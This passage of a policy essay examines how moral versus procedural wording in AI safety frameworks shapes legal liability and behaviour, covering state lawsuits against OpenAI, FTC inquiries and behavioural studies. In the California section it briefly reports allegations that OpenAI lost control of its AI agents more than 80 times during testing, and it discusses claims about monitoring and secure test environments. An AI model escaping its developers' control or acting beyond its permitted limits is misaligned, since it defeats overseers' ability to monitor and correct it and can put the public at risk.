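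The rule may also give companies a reason to say less. An executive who worries about losing control of a model gains no legal advantage by discussing that worry in an interview, and a badly worded sentence could be used as evidence against the company. Large developers must publish some documents, but they can keep them vague, and the law doesn't require them to give interviews or write blog posts.

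Gallagher thinks that companies are already limiting their legally binding promises. She describes Anthropic's compliance framework as "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI (2026) likewise said, when announcing its own compliance document, that the Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Companies are probably doing this more because of the duty to follow a published framework than because of the rule against misleading statements, since that rule also covers what they say about catastrophic risk in voluntary policies. Nor has the rule stopped OpenAI from discussing danger. It published two long posts about Astra's capabilities and risks after SB 53 took effect.

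### When "safe" is a factual claim

Everyday words might bind a company more than technical ones, because customers see and rely on them. American consumer law allows states and the Federal Trade Commission to act against deceptive marketing even if the company made no formal commitment. Broadly, marketing is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. Courts and regulators consider the overall impression, including what an advertisement leaves out, so marketing can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true.

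A common defence is that the words were "puffery", meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable customer would rely on it. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan was puffery by itself but became a misleading factual claim when Papa John's used it alongside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not proved that the claim influenced what customers bought.

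"Safe" can be puffery or a factual claim. In 2015 a federal judge in California let taxi companies continue a lawsuit against Uber over advertisements that said its rides were the safest on the road. The judge thought customers could understand the advertisements as a measurable comparison with taxis, but didn't decide whether Uber had deceived anyone.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, under laws on deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance among others, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. One section of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has the heading "Defendants Market ChatGPT as Trustworthy, Reliable, and Safe". The messages it relies on would be unequally easy to defend as puffery:

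| Message | Could someone check it? | How a court might treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Hardly | Probably puffery |
| GPT-5 is like having "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Partly, by testing its answers | Arguable, because the exaggeration still suggests expertise |
| ChatGPT's agent "surpasses human performance" on some data science tasks | Yes, with a benchmark | A factual claim, which may be true |
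| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers (Florida's summary of OpenAI's messages to parents) | Partly, from tests and records of harm | Probably a factual claim, especially if it refers to particular parental controls |

The statement about OpenAI's mission is the broadest moral statement and probably the hardest to enforce. "Safe" becomes more enforceable when OpenAI says whom the product is safe for and what protects them. "Trustworthy" appears to be mostly Florida's description of the advertisements, including one that showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. OpenAI would gain little by avoiding the word, because consumer law covers implied messages.

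Florida still has to prove that the messages were false or misleading. It cites a study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. The study is relevant to ChatGPT's reliability but is weak evidence about its safety for teenagers. The allegations that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters bear more directly on safety. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the suit, according to Fortune (2026).

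Tech Policy Press reported that eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They also alleged that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

### California's suit over testing and monitoring

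California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the accusation as one of "deceptive safety claims", but the disputed statements are mostly about procedures. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

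These assurances should be easier to test in court than a general claim to be safe, because a court can use logs and witnesses to establish whether anyone was monitoring a particular experiment. Procedural wording can therefore bind a company under consumer law if the public takes it as a statement of fact. This counts against the idea that moral wording is always more binding than procedural wording.

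OpenAI gave part of its answer before the suit, saying that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the July attack. Even if true, this may not help it much, because California alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes those safeguards when it experiments on models. OpenAI can also point to the pause in training and the stricter controls it introduced afterwards. These are evidence that it took the problem seriously, but not that its earlier assurances were accurate.

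The title page of the complaint against OpenAI cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a broken promise. A business can be liable for endangering the public even if it never described its safeguards, so saying less about them would give OpenAI little protection against that claim.

Consumer law can also lead to much larger penalties than SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, against SB 53's $1 million, but a court can find a very large number of violations in one marketing campaign. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. Johnson & Johnson knew the implants could cause serious complications, whereas California has yet to prove what OpenAI knew when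 it made its assurances.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

In October 2024, the privacy group EPIC filed *In re OpenAI*, which asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI for unfair and deceptive practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, in an inquiry it began that summer. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has not accused either company of anything in its current inquiries. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

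If the FTC finds that a company deceived customers, it can seek an order to stop. It usually can't fine the company for a first offence, but breaking the order can lead to fines. The FTC can also act against a practice as "unfair" if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Congress wrote this evaluative standard into law, so a company can't weaken it by rewriting its own safety policy.

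## How people respond to moral and procedural wording

Engineers and managers can read a safety framework while there is still time to prevent harm, whereas courts and regulators usually read it after something has gone wrong. According to the narrowing account, if a framework describes engineers' and managers' duty as a series of steps, they will complete the steps and stop thinking about the danger.

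A researcher could test the narrowing account directly by giving two groups of AI developers the same duty in different words. One group might read "It is irresponsible to release a model that scores above 20% on the weapons test, and you must not do it." The other might read "Release requires a score of 20% or less on the weapons test." The researcher would then describe a model that scores 12% but has another alarming ability that the test doesn't measure. If the account is right, more people in the second group would approve the release without raising the problem.

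None of the studies below compared how people respond to moral and procedural wording. The experiments varied other things, such as the name of a game or the presence of a fine, and the workplace studies asked people about jobs and programmes that differed in much more than wording.

### A code of ethics and 11 dilemmas

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American software professionals to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and showed them a short version of the code. They told the others only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Participants then read 11 dilemmas, many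 adapted from questions programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any dilemma, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write software that cheats a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't. (The published table calls the options A and B, but the students' answers make clear which was which.)

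That is 43% against 38%, and with groups this small the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24. The researchers could easily have missed a useful effect, such as the code dissuading one developer in ten from cheating. They acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results.

The bigger problem for the question of wording is that both groups heard moral language. One sentence about strong ethical standards may have had whatever effect moral words have, leaving little for the code to add. So the experiment is some evidence against giving developers a long code when they already know the company claims to care about ethics, but it doesn't show how they would have answered if the company had talked only about compliance. The developers were also describing what they would do, rather than making decisions that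 could delay a launch or annoy a manager.

Earlier studies of codes had mixed results. The 1998 study on which McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment, by Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard, tested business students and also found no effect. But McNamara and colleagues cite six other studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code.

The 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards gave more honest answers than the others, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may respond better to news stories that resemble their own decisions. But the study did not randomly assign students to learn about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may be more careful anyway.

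### Renaming a game

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross isolated wording much better in a 2004 paper by changing only the name of a game. Their participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In the first experiment, 48 male Stanford students played seven rounds. The researchers called it the "Community Game" for some students and the "Wall Street Game" for others. In the first round, roughly two-thirds of players cooperated in the "Community Game" and about a third in the "Wall Street Game". The students' dormitory advisers had predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions were useless. An experiment with Israeli pilots had similar results.

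Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* lists several experiments in which people cooperated more in a "community" game than in a "Wall Street" or "stock market" game. It also cites a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more in "international negotiations" than in "economic bargaining".

Later experiments suggest that a warm name for a game changes what players expect of each other, rather than making them kinder. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found in 2012 that the effect of the name disappeared when the players moved one after the other, and also when only one of them controlled her own move. Bernold et al. (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, explain why the order of moves matters. If the name made people want to cooperate more, it should still work when they take turns,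 but if it only helps them guess what the other player will do, it should stop working once they can see what that player has done.

A game's name can even have the opposite of the expected effect. In a repeated game with leaders and followers, reported in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more when the game was called the Wall Street game. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what the players expected of each other.

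If this explanation is right, an engineer deciding alone whether to approve a release is much like the player whose partner has no move to make, and moral wording might not affect her at all. The wording could matter more between companies. A developer that expects its rivals to stop at a dangerous threshold has more reason to stop there itself, which is the problem Anthropic raised when it rewrote its policy. But companies can watch what their rivals release, and when nearly every developer calls itself "responsible", the others can infer very little from the word.

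Procedural wording is closer to a neutral description of the game than to "Wall Street," so the contrast between "community" and "Wall Street" also isn't one between moral and procedural words. Christoph Engel and David Rand reported in 2014 that people cooperated about as much under a neutral description as under a cooperative one, and less under a competitive one. On that evidence, a framework could do more damage by describing AI development as a race than by describing it in procedural terms.

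### When a penalty changes the question

Procedural rules often come with modest penalties, and two studies suggest that a modest penalty can be worse than none. *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) describes three experiments on situations in which each person gains by not cooperating but everyone loses if nobody cooperates. In the first two, people cooperated less when monitoring and penalties were weak than when there were none.

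One possible explanation is that people judge what kind of decision they face before they choose what to do. They tend to ask whether breaking an agreement would be wrong when there is no penalty, but when there is one, they ask whether breaking it is worth risking the penalty. If the penalty is small and unlikely, they often decide that it is.

In Tenbrunsel and Messick's study, participants played manufacturers whose industry had agreed to limit its toxic emissions, a situation closer to a voluntary AI framework than most laboratory games. The researchers added a penalty but did not change the agreement's wording. Their results therefore show a danger of weak enforcement, and would apply equally to a rule worded "Do not wrong the public" that carried a trivial fine.

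The better-known study took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children after closing time and a teacher had to wait. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late collections for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (then about $2.70) for parents who were more than ten minutes late. They removed it at the start of week 17. These are the average numbers of late collections per centre each week:

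| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late collections roughly doubled in the centres with a fine, and they didn't fall again when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract hadn't mentioned lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would do something drastic, such as expelling the child. They could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The second is that the fine changed which social norm parents applied. They had treated the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, but once they were paying for her time, they felt entitled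 to buy as much as they liked.

The first explanation applies less well to AI companies, because a statute usually states its maximum penalty and a company's lawyers would learn little from a fine about the worst the regulator can do. The second could still apply if managers begin to treat a fine for a missing report as a cost of releasing early. The notice to parents also called the payment a "fine", which implies wrongdoing. If parents did come to see it as a price, they did so despite that wording.

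Later tests complicate this result. When researchers described the day-care situation in online surveys, a fine made respondents less inclined to be late, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine was gone. Surveys are a weaker test than a real day-care centre because respondents don't have to leave work early to avoid the fine, but the original result also comes from only six centres in one city.

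In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) tried to find out which people react this way. They paid participants in advance to do a task. Those who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. On average, people did as much of the work with a fine as without one, because selfish participants worked more when there was a fine and those who generally cared about others worked less.

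The researchers then had the fine go to the experimenter instead of the partner. Participants could no longer treat it as compensation, and those who cared about others complied more. This experiment comes closer than the day-care study to changing only what a penalty means. The civil penalties in California's SB 53 resemble the second arrangement, because the developer doesn't pay them to the people it endangered. But a company doesn't have a generous or selfish temperament, and the manager who chooses to break a rule rarely pays the fine herself.

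A finding of fault might also keep companies from treating a fine as the price of breaking a rule. Sooy (2016), in *How the Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, describes a dispute over the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which often lets companies settle without admitting or denying fault. Critics argue that this reduces fines to a "cost of business", while the agency's defenders say it can pursue more offenders that way. But admitting fault can also expose a company to other lawsuits, so requiring an admission changes more than the wording of a settlement.

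### Values and compliance programmes at work

Ethics programmes in large companies are closer to the setting of an AI framework, since employees work under them for years. In *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, Weaver and Treviño (1999) asked employees of a large financial services company how they saw its programme. Broadly, the programme had a compliance orientation if it seemed designed to make people follow rules and to catch those who didn't, and a values orientation if it seemed designed to affirm ethical values.

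Employees who saw a values orientation scored better on seven measures of attitudes and behaviour, and those who saw a compliance orientation scored better on four. The link between either orientation and employees' willingness to report misconduct depended on how much they saw of the other.

The result gives some support to people who want frameworks to talk about values, but not to the stronger claim that an emphasis on compliance drives ethics out. The same employees could see an emphasis on both values and compliance in one programme, and each was associated with some benefit. *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, from the business ethics research network Ethical Systems, lists among its open questions whether too much emphasis on compliance "crowds out" ethics.

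Weaver and Treviño measured employees' impressions of the programme, which could have been shaped by many things besides its wording. Someone with an honest and considerate manager might describe the programme as values-based and also be more willing to report misconduct, regardless of the handbook's wording. Causation could also run the other way, as people who already like the company might credit it with good values.

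Workforce's *How Your Ethics Programs Are Perceived* (1999) describes a larger survey, in which the accounting firm Arthur Andersen questioned more than 2,800 employees of six large American companies. Ethics programmes were more likely to succeed if employees thought management wanted to guide behaviour and reinforce the company's values than if they thought the purpose was to catch lawbreakers or improve the company's image.

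The finding about image suggests that when a company engages in ethics washing, adopting moral wording to impress outsiders, its own staff may take the programme less seriously. Arthur Andersen, which had studied what makes ethics programmes succeed, itself collapsed in 2002 over its work for Enron.

### Why ethics staff write procedures

In technology companies, the people who turn moral words into procedures are often the ones who care most about the moral words. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed such people, whom they call "ethics owners", for *Owning Ethics* (2019). Ethics owners are employees whose job is to get the rest of a company to deal with ethical problems. They have to work with industry habits such as faith in technical solutions, confidence in the judgement of talented engineers, and the assumption that ethics must be compatible with profit.

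A checklist or a review suits those habits much better than an open-ended argument about justice. An ethics owner with no authority over a product team can ask the team to complete a review, and thousands of engineers can use the same form. The danger is that the company comes to treat a problem as ethical only if it fits on the form. The form will probably leave out questions such as whether the company should build the product at all.

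This evidence partly supports both main accounts. Ethics owners need procedures to get anything done, as the specification account would predict. The procedures also leave some questions out, which supports the narrowing account. But corporate priorities had already made those questions hard to ask, so the procedural wording may be more a result of the narrowing than its cause.

Later interviews describe the same difficulty with more attention to what it costs the staff. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues studied people responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. They found decoupling between policies, practices and outcomes, and identified three obstacles:

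- Companies organised work around product launches, and ethics staff struggled to get their concerns treated as a priority.
- Companies rewarded teams for meeting numerical targets, and ethical improvements were hard to measure.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

As a result, individuals took a personal risk when they raised a problem, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. An employee in that position may reasonably prefer procedural wording, because "The policy requires this test before launch" is safer to say to a powerful colleague than "I think this launch is wrong".

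Knowing that something is wrong may not help much without the power to act on it. For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21, across several continents and many kinds of employer. The practitioners' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many recognised a problem without help from an ethical code or framework, but couldn't resolve it because of their employer's incentives or their own insecure position.

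Interviews like these attract people who have something to say about ethics at work, and probably a disproportionate number who are frustrated. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how the obstacles operate but poor evidence of how common they are. They also don't compare teams that worked under different wording. But if these employees are right about what stops them, rewriting a policy in stronger moral language would help them less than giving someone the authority to delay a launch.

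### Simulated employees and the NIST framework

A simulation from 2026 points in a similar direction, although it involved no employees. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, asked the language model GPT-5.5 to play staff at a consumer lender who had to apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They varied three things:

- The role: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager or the employee in charge of the system.
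- The system: a conventional model that scores the risk of a loan, or an AI assistant that helps the people who decide on loans.
- The problem: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, or staff relying too heavily on the system.

This gave 24 combinations, and GPT-5.5 answered each one five times, for 120 answers. A language model then scored them. An answer had "governance value" if it would improve the organisation's ability to notice, decide on or correct a problem. It counted as "risk reduction" only if it also described a concrete way those improvements would make harm less likely or less severe.

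All 120 answers showed a full understanding of the assigned role and turned the framework into sensible work for it. Only 57 had governance value, and only 22 achieved risk reduction. The role made a large difference to governance value:

| Simulated role | Turned the framework into work for the role | Had governance value |
|---|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
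| Middle manager | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Simons and Broniatowski attribute the simulated executives' advantage to their authority rather than to better reasoning. Executives could pause a system or pay for a correction, whereas the system owner could write an excellent monitoring plan that never reached anyone with the power to act on it. Risk reduction depended more on the type of system. It appeared in 17 of the 60 answers about the scoring model but only 5 of the 60 about the AI assistant, and in none of the 20 about staff relying too heavily on the assistant. Someone can adjust a scoring model's thresholds and error rates, while over-reliance develops gradually in how people work.

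Some of these results follow from the scoring rules. An answer needed a strong connection to authority to get full marks for moving the framework's work through the organisation, and the prompts had already given the executives more authority. The rules also defined risk reduction as a further step after governance value, so, unsurprisingly, no answer achieved risk reduction without governance value. The gap between 57 and 22 is more informative, because an answer with governance value could also have described how it would reduce the risk, and most did not do so convincingly.

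A simulated manager also has no career to protect and no launch date to meet, pressures that ethics staff described in the interviews. GPT-5.5 wrote about escalating a problem but never had to raise one with a colleague in person. Simons and Broniatowski say they did not aim to predict what real staff would do. They argue that the test was conservative because the simulated staff knew unusually well who was responsible for what, and most of their answers still fell short. That is reasonable with respect to knowledge, but a real middle manager may also have allies and informal ways of getting a decision that the prompts left out.

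Every simulated employee worked from the same NIST text, so the results can't show whether different wording would have changed the answers. Researchers could easily rerun the simulation with the same duties stated in moral language, but this would measure GPT-5.5's response to the wording rather than people's. Simons and Broniatowski want the next tests to use human participants or real teams, and to compare organisations that are better and worse at governing themselves.
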